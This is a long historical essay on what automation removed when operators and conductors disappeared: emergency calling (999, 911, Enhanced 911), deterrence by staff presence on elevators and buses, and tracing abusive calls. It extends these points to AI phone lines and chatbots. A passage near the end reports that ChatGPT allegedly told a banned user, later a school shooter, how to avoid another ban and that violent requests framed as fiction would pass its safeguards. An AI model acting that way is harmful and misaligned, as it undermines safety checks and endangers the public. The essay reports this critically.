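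Better evidence comes from Bryant Pond, Maine, where Richmond (1972) described a hand-cranked exchange while it was still working. The owners ran the switchboard from their living room and generally knew where the 300 subscribers were. During a fire they kept one line open and rang the volunteers the fire chief wanted. If a caller was alone and in trouble, someone often went over to wait with them. The article is an affectionate magazine feature, but it describes practice at the time, and it closely matches what Carpenter remembered of Iowa.

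These accounts are believable for small exchanges, but they don't describe city service. Levine found that operators in large exchanges could not depart from a script, and had to transfer customers to an information operator if they insisted on talking. Even in a smaller office, an operator might know no more than the caller. Judy Griffith, one of about 18 operators in a Vermont office, described one such call in *Yes, Thank You*, an interview from about 1939. A frantic man had heard a radio play about an invasion from Mars and asked if it was true. She didn't know, and when he begged her to call New York to find out, she told him she couldn't.

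At Randalia and Bryant Pond, answering emergency calls was part of the operators' job, not an informal check. But the operators learned much of what made their answers useful by living in the town. A company could move its operators to a larger centre, keep "emergency calls" on their list of duties, and lose that knowledge without noticing.

### The Wimpole Street fire

On 10 November 1935 a fire at a doctor's house at 27 Wimpole Street, London, killed five women. Norman Macdonald, a doctor who lived opposite, wrote to The Times that he had dialled 0 to report the fire but the exchange had not answered. He asked how an operator could know which calls were urgent. Other readers reported delays of two, five and ten minutes.

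Macdonald's exchange, Welbeck, was almost certainly automatic, although *London's Forgotten Disasters* (M@, 2015) describes it as manual. The government had named Welbeck as the next automatic exchange to open (Hansard, 1928), and Macdonald said that he dialled 0. On a manual exchange he would only have had to lift the receiver. His ordinary calls went through switches without an operator, and he had to wait for a person only because he needed help.

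Nobody established why he got no answer. The Postmaster-General, Major Tryon, told Parliament that the operator, "a reliable and experienced man", insisted that the first call to reach him about that time came at 6.40 a.m. from the subscriber's wife, and that he answered it promptly (Hansard, 1935). Tryon could not explain what had happened to the earlier call. *Sixty Years of 999* (1997), a history supplied by the telephone company BT, states that calls from other neighbours had jammed the switchboard. That is plausible, but the Post Office, which ran the telephones, investigated and did not reach that conclusion.

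The delay probably made no difference to the victims. When Macdonald tried to call, between 6.35 and 6.40, the fire brigade had already received a signal from a street alarm and a telephone call through another exchange. He hung up when he heard the engines. Tryon said that the brigade arrived between 6.36 and 6.37, while an earlier Post Office statement, quoted by Wilcox (2019) in *‘Dial 999!’*, put the first alarm at 6.33 and the arrival at 6.35. Neither set of times supports M@'s suggestion that Macdonald's call might have averted the tragedy.

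Macdonald's question was still a good one, although an operator at a manual switchboard could not have answered it either, because a lamp looked the same whether the caller wanted a plumber or a fire engine. But once callers dialled routine calls themselves, those who still needed an operator dialled 0 and joined a separate queue. If the Post Office staffed that queue for enquiries, someone reporting a fire could wait behind people making enquiries.

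A government committee examined complaints from nine districts and found that about 0.11 per cent of emergency calls led to one. Wilcox concludes that the public alarm was out of proportion. The rate suggests that most calls went well, but it counts only complaints, and a caller who gave up and ran to a street alarm might never have made one.

### A number that meant "urgent"

Members of Parliament and newspaper readers proposed remedies, including a card by each telephone with the numbers of the nearest fire and police stations, and a special button or lever, which the engineers could not make work. In April 1936 the committee recommended a three-digit code that would be easy to remember, easy to dial in darkness or thick smoke, and hard to dial by accident. The first choice was 111, but the committee feared false calls, because a jiggled hook could register as a dialled 1. The code 999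 was much less likely to occur by chance, but it was slow to dial, and people were still writing to Scotland Yard to complain about this in the 1960s.

The government announced the 999 service for London's automatic exchanges on 30 June 1937. When someone dialled the number, a lamp lit at a special position on the switchboard, a large red light came on above it and a klaxon sounded. An operator answered and connected the caller to the police, fire brigade or ambulance service. According to a 1951 Post Office journal quoted in the BBC's *Dial 999*, the noise was too much for some operators, who "had to be carried out".

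The caller now decided that the case was urgent, while the operator still decided whom to call. The assistant postmaster-general, Walter Womersley, advised people to dial 999 even if they knew the fire station's own number, according to Hansard's *Telephone emergency calls*. Some Londoners doubted this advice because the exchange had to relay the message, London Fire Brigade notes. Major Herbert, an MP, complained in the same debate as Womersley that callers once had only to lift the receiver. Yet the Post Office had also fitted street kiosks on manual exchanges with an emergency push-button, as Hansard (1937) records. Callers there also needed a way to summon an operator without the usual coins.

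Londoners made 1,336 calls to 999 in the first week, of which 91 were pranks. Another 1,896 emergency calls came in on 0. Wilcox found a Post Office study of how many genuine emergency callers used the new code. The share was 36.2 per cent in the first week, 50 per cent over the first month and 69.7 per cent by the end of the fifth. The Post Office had written to 350,000 subscribers and changed the labels on their dials, but after five months about three in ten emergency callers still dialled 0 and waited in the same queue as people with enquiries.

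People also used the signal for things that were not urgent. In late November 1937 the police began taking 999 calls under a new arrangement, and received 460 in the first 24 hours and 311 in the next. A minister told Parliament that just under half justified the use of the number (Hansard, 1937). One woman called because she had found a matchstick and a beetle in her bread. By 2011 mobile phones had made the problem much larger. BT and Cable & Wireless took about 37 million 999 calls that year and put only half of them through, because the rest were pranks or accidental calls. An operator who hears silence has to decide whether the phone dialled by accident or the caller is in danger. Callers who cannot speak can now press 55 to show that the emergency is real.

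Glasgow got 999 in 1938. The war delayed expansion, but all large towns had the service by 1948. It reached the whole country in 1976, when Britain closed its last manual exchange.

### Dialling 0 in the United States

American telephone companies kept the operator as their emergency service for much longer. When Lewiston, Maine, changed to dial telephones in December 1947, the fire chief in neighbouring Auburn asked people not to dial the fire department directly, saying that looking up the number in the new directory could waste time. He told them to dial the operator and say "Emergency – Fire", the Sun Journal recounts.

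This worked well while the operator was nearby. Burton writes in *911*, an opinionated history of the emergency number, that telephone companies began to centralise their operators at about the time they introduced dialling. He grew up with operators who knew the police chief, the fire chief and the doctor, and could find any of them. Later, he writes, dialling 0 could reach someone up to 500 miles away who had never heard of his town. Callers could instead search the directory for the right agency, but this was hard in suburbs with several fire districts and private ambulance firms. Agencies often hung up on callers who needed a different one.

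AT&T announced 911 as a national emergency number in January 1968, and an Alabama politician made the first call on 16 February. Smithsonian magazine's *Dial Up the Story of the First 911 Call* reports that the service covered 17 per cent of the population in 1976 and 50 per cent in 1987. By the end of the century it covered nearly 93 per cent, according to figures quoted by Fox News.

The slow spread was largely due to who answered the calls. The British Post Office ran the network and its own operators took the calls, so it mainly had to mark them as urgent. In the United States, 911 calls went to public agencies. The independent telephone companies objected in 1968 that most of their communities had no single agency to take the calls, and predicted disputes over who would run and pay for one. Burton suspects that AT&T, whose operators had been answering emergency calls, wanted to shift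 the cost to taxpayers, but admits that the motive may never be known.

### Finding the caller and warning the neighbours

A caller who reached a local operator on a manual exchange did not have to give an address. A lamp showed which line was calling, and in a small town the operator knew whose house it was. Early 911 systems, which NCT911's *History of 9-1-1 innovation* describes as a simple two-way call, required the caller to know the address and be able to say it. Calls from the edge of a city could also go to the wrong authority.

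AT&T began to develop a substitute in the early 1970s. In a pilot in Alameda County, California, the equipment sent each call to the centre responsible for the caller's address and displayed the telephone number, according to Hamilton County 911's *9-1-1 History*. The developed system, known as Enhanced 911, looked up the number in a file of street addresses and displayed the matching address. In Britain, the 1997 BT history still called an address on the screen "state-of-the-art".

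By then mobile phones were undoing the improvement, because a mobile number is not tied to a fixed location. In 2009 the US government gave more than $40 million to help call centres locate people on mobile and internet telephones, according to *DOT in 911 History*, a federal timeline. Finding the right floor of a building was even harder, and Police1 describes a later effort to give responders "the door to kick down".

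The general ring had no direct replacement on a dial exchange, which connects one caller to one number. Towns had sirens, but people who heard one did not know what had happened. In Bryant Pond, as soon as the siren sounded, many people always called the switchboard to ask where the fire was. In 2012 the United States introduced Wireless Emergency Alerts, which send a short text to mobile phones in a chosen area. With these alerts, one person can again tell a whole district what is wrong.

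The table gives a rough estimate of each delay, counted from the first public automatic exchange in Britain (1912) and the first Bell dial telephones in the United States (1919).

| Function | Substitute | Delay until first use | Delay until wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a call as urgent, Britain | 999 | 25 years | 64 years (whole country) |
| Marking a call as urgent, United States | 911 | 49 years | 68 years (half the population) |
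| Knowing where the caller is, United States | Enhanced 911 | Just over 50 years | About 80 years |
| Warning a whole district, United States | Wireless Emergency Alerts | 93 years | – |

These are upper limits, because many towns changed to dial decades after 1919, and some kept a nearby operator on 0 for years afterwards. Lewiston converted in December 1947, just over 20 years before the first 911 call anywhere. In each case, though, the substitute arrived long after the companies began removing the operators. Telephone engineers had no technical reason to wait so long for a special number. London's received its first call less than two years after the fire.

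### Getting past an AI system to a person

When an AI system answers a company's telephone, every caller starts where Macdonald did. Routine requests go through without a person, but anyone with an unusual problem has to reach one. The system can transfer a call when the caller asks for a person or presses a key, or when the software infers from the caller's words that something is wrong. A fixed rule can also trigger a transfer after a long silence or several failed attempts to understand the caller. AT&T's 1920 equipment worked similarly when it passed an incompletely dialled number to an employee.

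A request from the caller is the simplest trigger, but it works only if callers know they can ask. Londoners had received letters and new dial labels, but most of those with genuine emergencies still did not use 999 in its first week. A company that hides the option to speak to a person will presumably do worse. Some callers will ask for a person because they prefer one, so a request does not show that a case is urgent.

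Software that listens for signs of trouble can help people who do not know the signal or do not realise they need it. Suppose a woman calls her electricity company about a bill and mentions that the power is off and her husband uses a breathing machine. An attentive clerk would interrupt her to deal with the emergency. An AI system may do so too, but such cases are rare, which makes this difficult even for an accurate system.

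If a line takes 10,000 calls a day and 20 are urgent, a system that recognises 95 per cent of urgent calls will catch 19 and miss one. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary calls, it will transfer about 200 of those to staff. Fewer than one in eleven of the transferred calls will be urgent, compared with almost half of the 999 calls that reached the police in November 1937. To match that proportion without missing more emergencies, the system would have to cut its false alarms to about 0.2 per cent of ordinary calls. If the company instead makes the system less sensitive to save staff time, the system will miss more people like the woman with the bill.

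The failure rate that matters is the share of urgent callers who never reach a person who can help. Incident databases cannot provide this rate because they do not count the calls that went well. A company's own statistics can also mislead. If it measures the share of calls that end without a transfer, it counts a caller who gives up as a success. The Welbeck operator's account had the same gap, since he could report only the calls that had reached him. To find the missed cases, a company would have to call back a sample of people who hung up, or have testers call with staged emergencies and count how many get through.

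Even a correctly transferred call can fail at the receiving end. During the London ambulance breakdown of 1992, callers had dialled the right number, but too few people were available to answer. An AI system that recognises an emergency and then places the caller in the ordinary queue for an agent makes emergency calls wait with ordinary ones, as they did in 1935. The call needs priority, as 999 gave it. The person who answers needs to see where the caller is and what they have already said, and needs the authority to act, or at least to know who has it. A distant agent with a script may be no more useful than Burton's operator 500 miles away.

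The risks are greater if an emergency service uses AI to decide which calls reach its staff. Half of Britain's 999 calls in 2011 were accidental or pranks, and filtering them out would save staff time. But a filter trained to remove accidental calls may also remove some real emergencies, because a caller in danger may stay silent, whisper or pretend to order a pizza. Silent callers can press 55 to get through, but only if they know about it and can reach the keypad.

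## The deterrent effect of a person being present

A person with some duty to a place changes how others behave there simply by being in it. This is *deterrence by presence*. For example, a man who meant to rob an elevator passenger might see an operator at the controls and give up the idea, and the operator would never know. By contrast, an intermediary has to notice something and act on it to catch a mistake or send for a doctor.

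Nobody can count the robberies that a person's presence prevented, so researchers can only compare places or periods with and without that person, then ask what else differed. Hardly anyone made that comparison for elevators, but several people made it for buses and trams, whose owners removed conductors to save money.

### Watched streets and place managers

Jane Jacobs gave the idea its best-known form in *The uses of sidewalks* (1961). She argued that shopkeepers, people at windows and customers walking to a bar do more than the police to keep a city street safe, mostly without thinking about it. She called them "eyes upon the street". From her own window she once saw a man struggling with a girl of eight or nine, who turned out to be his daughter. Before Jacobs had decided what to do, the woman from the butcher's shop, the delicatessen owner, the locksmith and several others had come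 to their doors to watch.

On rich streets without shops, residents paid for the same service. Few people walked on the residential part of Park Avenue in New York, and Jacobs thought it would become "woefully dangerous" if rents fell too low to pay for "doormen and elevator men". In her view, public housing towers already had this problem because their architects had copied expensive apartment houses, but there was no money for staff. Anyone could enter the elevators and corridors, where they couldn't be seen from outside.

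Jacobs describes a Brooklyn housing project, under the pseudonym Blenheim Houses, whose corridors were open to view. Tenants used the corridors as porches and picnic grounds, and there was no trouble with crime or vandalism there, though there was a great deal in the elevators and fire stairs. Intruders would take an elevator to a high floor and jam its doors so that nobody could bring it down. The comparison is useful because the tenants were the same, but the crime and vandalism may simply have moved from the corridors to the nearby stairs.

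Criminologists later sorted the people who do this watching into three types. Felson's *Those Who Discourage Crime* distinguishes a "guardian", who watches a possible target, from a "handler", who knows the possible offender, as a parent does. A "place manager", a term from the criminologist John Eck, looks after a location, as a doorman, receptionist or bus driver does.

Felson also ranks people by how much responsibility they have for preventing crime. A guard is assigned that duty and may lose his job if he fails. Other employees have only a "diffuse" responsibility, which Felson expects to be weaker, and passers-by have less still. By this ranking, an elevator operator hired only to drive the car would deter less crime than a doorman. But Pat Mayhew, a British researcher whom Felson cites, found that when many people are nearby, each may leave it to the others to act. An operator alone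 with his passengers had one advantage over a crowd, because he could not leave it to a colleague.

### Crime in elevators

In 1953 Martin Dwyer, president of a Chicago union of 4,000 elevator operators and starters, urged tenants to oppose automatic elevators. He said that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment houses, according to a clipping in Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953). Dwyer was trying to save his members' jobs, and the clipping gives no count of crimes. He also said that operators had certain police powers and carried badges. If so, protecting passengers was part of the job for at least some operators, and their buildings lost that protection when automatic elevators replaced them.

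The November 1963 New York news item that reported the fall in operator numbers also described frightened passengers. Some young women would not board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were in it. Yet no police figures indicated that crime had increased since automatic elevators became popular, Realtime1960s reports. This is weak evidence that crime stayed the same, since the police could have detected a change only if they recorded where in a building each crime took place. The women may also have kept the figures down by using other passengers as a substitute for the operator.

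New York State later required another substitute, a mirror in every self-service elevator in apartment buildings. Under the New York State Senate's *Mirrors in connection with self-service elevators*, the mirror must let people see whether anyone is inside before they get in. New York City's *Installation of Viewing Mirrors in Self-Service Elevators* adds that it must be made of polished metal, hang opposite the entrance and resist removal by the public. The state law probably dates from the late 1960s, because a neighbouring section on entrance doors refers to buildings put up or converted after 1 January 1968. It does not mention crime, but the obvious reason to look is that someone may be hiding beside the door. The mirror helps a passenger decide not to get in, but it doesn't protect her if an attacker gets in at the next floor.

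Public.Law's *N.Y. Multiple Dwelling Law Section 50-A* requires entrances to stay locked "except when an attendant shall actually be on duty", so it allows either an attendant or a lock. But another section, listed in the New York State Senate's *Fire Protection and Safety*, covers tenants' right to run a lobby attendant service themselves.

Television allowed someone to watch an elevator without riding in it. Joshua Shirley's "Telestarter" of 1952, an early design, put the operator at a console in the lobby. Shirley wanted to free the space operators took up for passengers, not to prevent crime, and Elevator World quotes him as wanting an eye that "would see everything but take up no room". By 1963 some newer New York buildings had cameras in their elevators and a screen for the doorman. One doorman said he had seen a man he did not recognise, gone after him and thrown him out. The man protested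 that he thought nobody had seen him, so the camera had not deterred him. Unlike an operator, whom everyone in the car can see, a camera deters only people who believe somebody is watching the screen.

The best-known statistics on crime in tall buildings come from the architect Oscar Newman. In 1968, Van Dyke Houses, a high-rise project in New York, had twice the crime rate of Brownsville Houses, a lower project across the street. *Room of One's Own*, The Harvard Crimson's review of Newman's book, reports that the tenants of the two projects were almost identical in family structure, welfare and similar characteristics. Newman blamed the buildings' design for the difference. *Crime as Opportunity*, a 1976 study by the British Home Office, notes that he also found the highest crime rates in the least observed parts of housing estates, such as elevators and staircases.

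Later work found a weaker link between building height and crime. *The effects of building size on personal crime and fear of crime* (Newman and Franck, 1982) used a household survey and found that building size had a large effect on residents' fear, but a smaller effect than expected on crimes against them. Kudrick and Voytek compared the crime problems that public housing residents reported. The size of the whole development mattered more than the type of building, and high-rises had fewer problems than their reputation suggested.

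None of these studies compares elevators with and without operators. If Jacobs was right about the money for staff, public housing towers had no operators in the first place. Newman's figures support the idea that crime concentrates in shared spaces that nobody can see into, and an elevator without an operator is such a space. The figures cannot show how many crimes an operator would have prevented.

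The same limit applies to elevator vandalism in New York's public housing, which cost the housing authority nearly $10 million a year in 1980 (Welsh and Cestare, 1993, *Elevator Vandalism Squad*). Investigators found that thieves taking parts caused most of the breakdowns, and that children playing in and on the elevators were being injured and killed. An operator would almost certainly have noticed a child climbing onto his car, but he might not have known about a thief in the machine room. In place of operators, the city used a police squad trained in elevator mechanics.

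### Buses with and without conductors

Bus conductors kept some order among the passengers while selling tickets. When British companies began to run buses with only a driver, researchers could compare the two kinds of bus in the same city. For the Home Office study, a researcher spent five evenings in two Manchester garages inspecting 99 double-deck buses, a random quarter of each type. The researcher scored the holes, tears and writing on every seat from 1 to 3 according to size, but excluded scratches because they followed a different pattern and may have come from baskets and umbrellas.

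| Type of bus | Average damage per seat, lower deck | Average damage per seat, upper deck |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 0.22 | 5.12 |
| Dual purpose, with a conductor on about 80% of journeys | 0.12 | 2.47 |
| Conductor, front entrance | 0.23 | 2.70 |
| Conductor, rear entrance | 0.37 | 1.97 |

Upper decks on driver-only buses had about twice as much damage as any others, even though these buses were the newest and vandals had had the least time with them. The company had also fitted some hard plastic seats on a quarter of them already, which it did only where vandalism was common.

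The conductor made little difference to damage downstairs. Driver-only buses had about as much there as front-entrance buses with a conductor, presumably because the driver was close enough to deter it. The oldest buses had the most damage, and the study attributes some of that to ordinary wear.

The conductor spent most of his time on the lower deck and left the upper deck unattended for long periods, so constant watching cannot explain why upper decks had less damage on buses with a conductor. Passengers upstairs knew that he might appear. The study suggests that stairs at the back of a bus helped for the same reason, since a vandal on the back seat could not see who was coming up. The evidence for this is weaker, because the pattern of damage did not differ significantly between front-entrance and rear-entrance buses when the researcher compared only those two types.

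The company had not assigned conductors at random. Buses with conductors tended to serve certain routes, and the study says only that there was no reason to think those routes attracted fewer vandals. One person made all the ratings, and no one else checked them. Children's choice of seat accounts for some of the difference between decks, but probably not much. On 47 journeys, about 21 per cent of upstairs passengers and 14 per cent of downstairs passengers looked under 16, but damage on driver-only buses was more than twenty times as great upstairs as downstairs.

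Assaults, however, appear to have been more common on buses with conductors. In 1984 a minister told Parliament that London Transport had found 4.3 times as many assaults per mile on these buses as on buses without conductors (Hansard (1984)). In 1989 another minister cited research that also found a lower risk of assaults on crews on one-person buses (Hansard (1989)). Both ministers were defending the removal of conductors against critics, but the result is plausible because a bus with a conductor has two employees to attack instead of one, and the conductor walks among the passengers asking for money.

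By then drivers had protection that conductors lacked, because London Buses had begun installing screens around its drivers in 1986. It recorded 896 assaults on staff in 1989, and staff on its 760 open-platform Routemasters, which still had conductors, were the most vulnerable, according to Commercial Motor's *Staff assaults rise* (1990). A rate per mile also doesn't account for how many passengers the buses carried, or how many of them had been drinking.

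Figures that would settle the matter for passengers do not seem to exist. When the MP Joan Ruddock asked how many women had been attacked on each kind of bus, the minister replied that London Regional Transport kept no central record of assaults on passengers (Hansard). A conductor may have made the bus safer for passengers while attracting some of the violence himself. An elevator operator shut in with a violent passenger was presumably in a similar position.

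Bus companies tried cameras as a substitute. Poyner's *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism* describes the first British trial, which Go-Ahead Northern began in November 1985 with one driver-only bus. By August 1986, two of the roughly 80 buses at the depot had working cameras and three had dummies. In May 1987 the depot repaired a third as many seats as it had a year earlier, and it had cut its cleaners from six to two.

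The surviving repair records start only after the first camera was in use, so they provide no baseline from before the cameras. The depot's deputy manager was also visiting schools, and staff falsely told the children that every bus had a camera and that the driver's mirror was a one-way mirror with another camera behind it. But when a tape showed a child doing damage, staff did take it to the school or the parents, and one father paid £25 because his daughter had put lipstick on a window. The company had replaced the conductor with the children's belief that someone was watching, and it followed up enough to make that belief credible. Poyner thought that children might eventually learn which buses had cameras.

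### Putting staff back on Dutch trams

The nearest thing to an experiment comes from the Netherlands, which removed conductors and later brought staff back. Conductors began to disappear in 1963, and machines took over stamping tickets from 1966. Fare-dodging and vandalism rose. In December 1984, about twenty years after the removal began, the transport minister allowed Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague to hire about 1,200 unemployed young people to check tickets, give information and make trams and metros safer.

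Buses got no extra staff, but passengers had to board at the front and show the driver a ticket. Van Andel (1988) evaluated both changes in *Crime prevention that works*. The table shows the percentage of passengers without a valid ticket before and after the changes.

| City | Trams, new staff | Metro, new staff | Buses, driver checks everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 17.7 → 9.0 | 23.5 → 6.5 | 9.2 → 1.7 |
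| Rotterdam | 5.8 → 3.7 | 4.0 → 2.6 | 3.8 → 1.3 |
| The Hague | 13.7 → 9.5 | – | 14.1 → 2.4 |

In every city, fare-dodging fell by the largest proportion on the buses, where the driver saw each passenger. Among trams with a serious fare-dodging problem, those in The Hague had the weakest result. Fare-dodging there fell at first and then levelled off. The new staff could not impose fines, so a passenger without a ticket risked only having to buy one or get off. The staff also rode the whole length of a route, on no more than a fifth of the trams, so a fare-dodger who saw them could wait for the next tram.

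Staff who stayed in one place were more effective against other kinds of trouble. Passengers felt that safety had improved most on The Hague's trams and in Rotterdam's metro stations, where staff were on duty continuously. Across the three cities, the share of passengers who had seen someone attacked or harassed in the previous three months fell from 11 to 3 per cent, and the share who had been victims fell from 5 to 2 per cent. The share who sometimes felt unsafe fell only from about 27 to 24 per cent. Tram drivers did not feel safer either, though they felt less lonely. In New York, fear had risen without any recorded increase in crime.

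The most careful comparison of vandalism was between two almost identical tram lines in Amsterdam. For three weeks the new staff were on the trams of one line for 29 per cent of the time and never boarded the other. Trams on the line without them took about 15 per cent longer to clean. In Rotterdam's metro stations, graffiti fell by about 30 per cent on the inside walls but stayed the same outside. The number of broken windows at street-level tram and bus shelters doubled, so some vandals may have moved there. Most of the remaining graffiti appeared after 11 p.m., when the staff had gone home.

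The evaluation had no comparison cities, and the first passenger survey took place after some of the new staff had started work. The companies were also fighting vandalism in other ways, such as replacing padded seats with hard ones. The new staff were there to check and deter, whereas the old conductor had done much of this while selling tickets. The results show what a visible official can do, but the old conductor's effect may have been smaller or larger.

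The project cost 49 million guilders a year and brought in about a third of that in fares, fines and avoided damage. The government also saved 21 million guilders in unemployment benefits, but this did not help the transport companies. A company that compared only wages with lost fares would have removed the conductors again. Most of the benefit went to passengers who were no longer harassed, and companies could not record that benefit in their accounts.

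### When a dangerous person talks to a machine

Suppose a pupil tells his mathematics tutor that he wants to hurt his classmates. She can see his face, ask what he means and phone his parents, even though that isn't what she was hired to do. If he tells a chatbot instead, nobody hears it unless the company has arranged for someone to. He may also say more because he feels that nobody is there. Removing the person can therefore weaken the deterrent while leaving a fuller record of what someone intends.

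The encyclopedia entry *Place Managers and Crime Places* extends the idea of a place manager to websites and servers. A company that runs a chatbot fits this description because it sets rules and controls access. Its usual tools are refusing requests and closing accounts, which mainly protect the service. The tutor can also act as what Felson calls a handler, because she knows who the boy is and who can influence him, while the company may know only an email address.

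A mass shooting in February 2026 at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, has made this difference a political issue. OpenAI had previously banned the attacker, an 18-year-old, from ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot then reportedly gave advice on avoiding another ban, and OpenAI faces several lawsuits.

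The details come from *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026), an investigation by the journalist Mark Follman for the magazine Mother Jones. It quotes the chatbot as advising, "You can still be twisted", as long as the user was clever about it. The chatbot allegedly explained that violent material would get past its safeguards if the user presented it as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine article does not describe its sources. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the federal government said Follman's article raised "serious questions", and Follman was still trying to get answers from OpenAI in late September.

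The ban means that OpenAI had detected a problem at least once. Like the New York doorman who threw out the stranger, it removed the person without alerting anyone else. The ban was also less effective, because a doorman would recognize the stranger if he came back, while a banned user can open a new account. Closing an account and telling the police are separate decisions, and a company that only closes the account protects its service but does nothing to protect the school. One case cannot show that calling the police would have prevented the attack. A tutor might also have failed to act, by taking the remark for a joke.

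A rule that sent every alarming conversation to the police would harm innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning serious violence. A filter that recognises 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 10,000 harmless people. The police would have to look into more than a hundred users for each dangerous one they found. Employees could sort the cases first, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations.

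The operator who connected a telephone call could listen to it, and in a village exchange she had time to. The owners of the Bryant Pond switchboard, whose knowledge of their subscribers was useful in a fire, must also have known things that some of them would have preferred to keep private. On a shared line, neighbours could listen too. When dialling took the operator off local calls, callers gained privacy without anyone passing a law, including people who made threatening calls.

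An operator who eavesdropped could follow only one call at a time and remember only some of it, but a company that stores conversations can search all of them years later, for a purpose nobody had in mind when the user was typing.

People who watch a place also make mistakes about who belongs there. Jacobs quotes a 1959 letter about two Puerto Rican boys, about 12 years old, who were sitting quietly on a bench in Stuyvesant Town, a New York housing development. Two guards approached from opposite directions, one spoke to the boys, and the boys left. The doorman's only stated reason for ejecting a man was that he did not recognise him. Software that looks for dangerous users can make similar mistakes. If attackers disguise their plans as fiction, a stricter filter will catch more attackers but also wrongly flag more novelists.

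Companies could at least say clearly what they will report and who will read it. A visible guard gives fair warning, unlike a hidden camera, and the Manchester conductor was effective upstairs because passengers knew he was aboard. But some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because it is not a person. If they expect it to call the police, they may not tell anyone.

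## Tracing who did what after the operator left

People are more careful when someone can later trace their actions to them. *Attribution* means establishing afterwards who or what took an action. A manual exchange provided some attribution as part of its normal operation, because the A operator could see from the lamp which line was calling. In a small exchange, if the person called complained while the cords were still plugged in, the operator could see which two lines she had joined.

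The operator's knowledge had limits. Nobody wrote a ticket for an ordinary local call, and a busy operator would not remember one two days later. In a city, the B operator saw only the trunk on which a call arrived. The lamp showed which line was in use but not who was using it.

In a dial exchange, the switches connected two lines and reset when the call ended. Telephone companies still recorded long-distance calls because they had to bill for them, but local calls usually left no record.

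### The complaints of 1966

Much of what we know about the consequences comes from the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Abusive and Harassing Telephone Calls* (1966), the transcript of hearings on two bills. Strangers had been calling the families of soldiers in Vietnam to gloat over a death or falsely report one. Other callers used obscenities, breathed heavily or hung up as soon as someone answered.

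The Bell System received about 375,000 complaints about abusive calls a year, and 46,023 in March 1966. Hubert Kertz, an AT&T vice-president, compared the March figure with more than 10 billion calls that month, although the company's table gave 8.5 billion. The lower total works out to about one complaint for every 185,000 calls.

Few of the people who complained found out who had called them. In March the Bell companies received 1,828 requests to identify a line and identified 307. Far more victims changed their number (11,029) or had it removed from the directory (10,053), and some probably did both. Courts convicted callers in 43 cases.

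Laws against abusive calls were of little use without a way to identify the caller. Thirty-eight states had such laws by 1966, and the Senate bills would have added a federal one. Ramsey Clark, the deputy attorney general, opposed the bills partly because nobody could tell whether a call had crossed a state line until someone traced it. The Bell companies had classified only 70 of the March complaints as interstate, and Kertz judged most of the problem to be local.

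In the spring of 1966, New York's telephone company set up an Annoyance Call Bureau, which put a person back between some callers and the people they called. The bureau was staffed by four supervisors and received more than 1,000 complaints in its first five weeks. A victim first had to keep a log for seven days, noting the time and length of each call, what the caller said and how the voice sounded. In extreme cases, the bureau then intercepted incoming calls, obtained the caller's number and put the call through.

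An industry bulletin printed in the Senate transcript describes a similar arrangement, in which an operator asked each caller for a name and number. Callers could lie, but according to the bulletin, anonymous callers often suspected a trace and hung up, so the operator could stop the abuse without learning who was responsible.

### How engineers recovered the caller's number

Kertz showed the senators three techniques, none of which worked on a call that was already over. The company could not find out who had made a call that a customer reported two nights later, but engineers could prepare for the next one if the calls came every night at two o'clock.

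The *false trouble card* used fault-finding equipment to trace abusive calls. In the exchanges Kertz described, control equipment set up each call and checked the lines. When it found a fault, it punched a card for the maintenance staff showing the time, the number called, the number calling and the switches in use. Engineers made a victim's line appear faulty so that the next call to it would produce a card. The victim reported when the abusive call had come, and an engineer found the card with that time and read the caller's number from it. Each digit was the sum of the values of its holes, so holes at 4 and 1 meant 5.

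On a manual board, the A operator ended a call by pulling the cords. Dialling gave this control to the caller, so a victim who hung up did not break the circuit, as Time's *The Telephone* explained. Engineers now gave the victim a small box with a switch. Turning it on sent a tone down the line, too high for most people to hear, which set off an alarm at the exchange. The switch also held the connection after the caller hung up, so maintenance staff could trace it back through the equipment. If the call had passed through several exchanges, they might get only as far as the incoming trunk and have to wait for another call to trace the rest.

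To confirm their suspicions, engineers attached a *pen register* to the suspect's line. It marked a paper tape each time the dial sent a pulse. When Kertz dialled 2926 for the committee, the pen made groups of two, nine, two and six marks. An engineer could compare the tape with the victim's log and rule out a false trace. Kertz stressed that none of this equipment let anyone listen to a conversation. But a pen register recorded every number the suspect dialled, including those of people who had nothing to do with the complaint.

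All three techniques identified a telephone line, which several people might use. Neighbours could share a party line. Even within one house, someone other than the subscriber might have made the calls, so the industry bulletin warned staff not to accuse the subscriber. Callers using coin telephones were even harder to identify. One man who had lost his job used them to make 20 or 30 harassing calls to his former employer, at 15 cents each, before anyone caught him.

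Warren French, who ran a small dial company in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley, traced calls by sending people to check the connection. The victim left the receiver off the hook and rang French from another telephone. A switchman confirmed that the two lines were still connected, and then the sheriff and a deputy went to both addresses to verify the connection. French had received 24 court orders for such traces since March 1964, and they had led to three convictions. A village operator could have looked at her board and seen which two lines were connected.

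Other countries had the same difficulty. In 1971 the British MP Joyce Butler complained that tracing the source of 300 nuisance calls had taken 18 months (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the Post Office had "well-tried methods" and declined to order it to improve its equipment.

Senator Edward Long, who sponsored one of the 1966 bills, told the committee about a more convenient design from Bell Laboratories. A customer whose line had the equipment could hold a connection by dialling one digit. Later services made tracing routine. With call trace, a customer dials a code after an abusive call and the company saves the caller's number for the police. Caller ID, which American companies introduced in the late 1980s, displays the number before anyone answers.

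Neither service needs a seven-day log, but caller ID can give a violent husband the number of the refuge his wife is calling from, which an operator would normally have kept to herself. Callers can also falsify the number displayed.

### Did dialling cause the abuse?

Removing the operator does not seem to have been enough to produce a wave of abusive calls. Most Bell telephones already had dial service by 1940, but Kertz said abusive calls had been "no real problem" before the Second World War. He suggested that publicity, changing times and the growing number of telephones had made them a problem.

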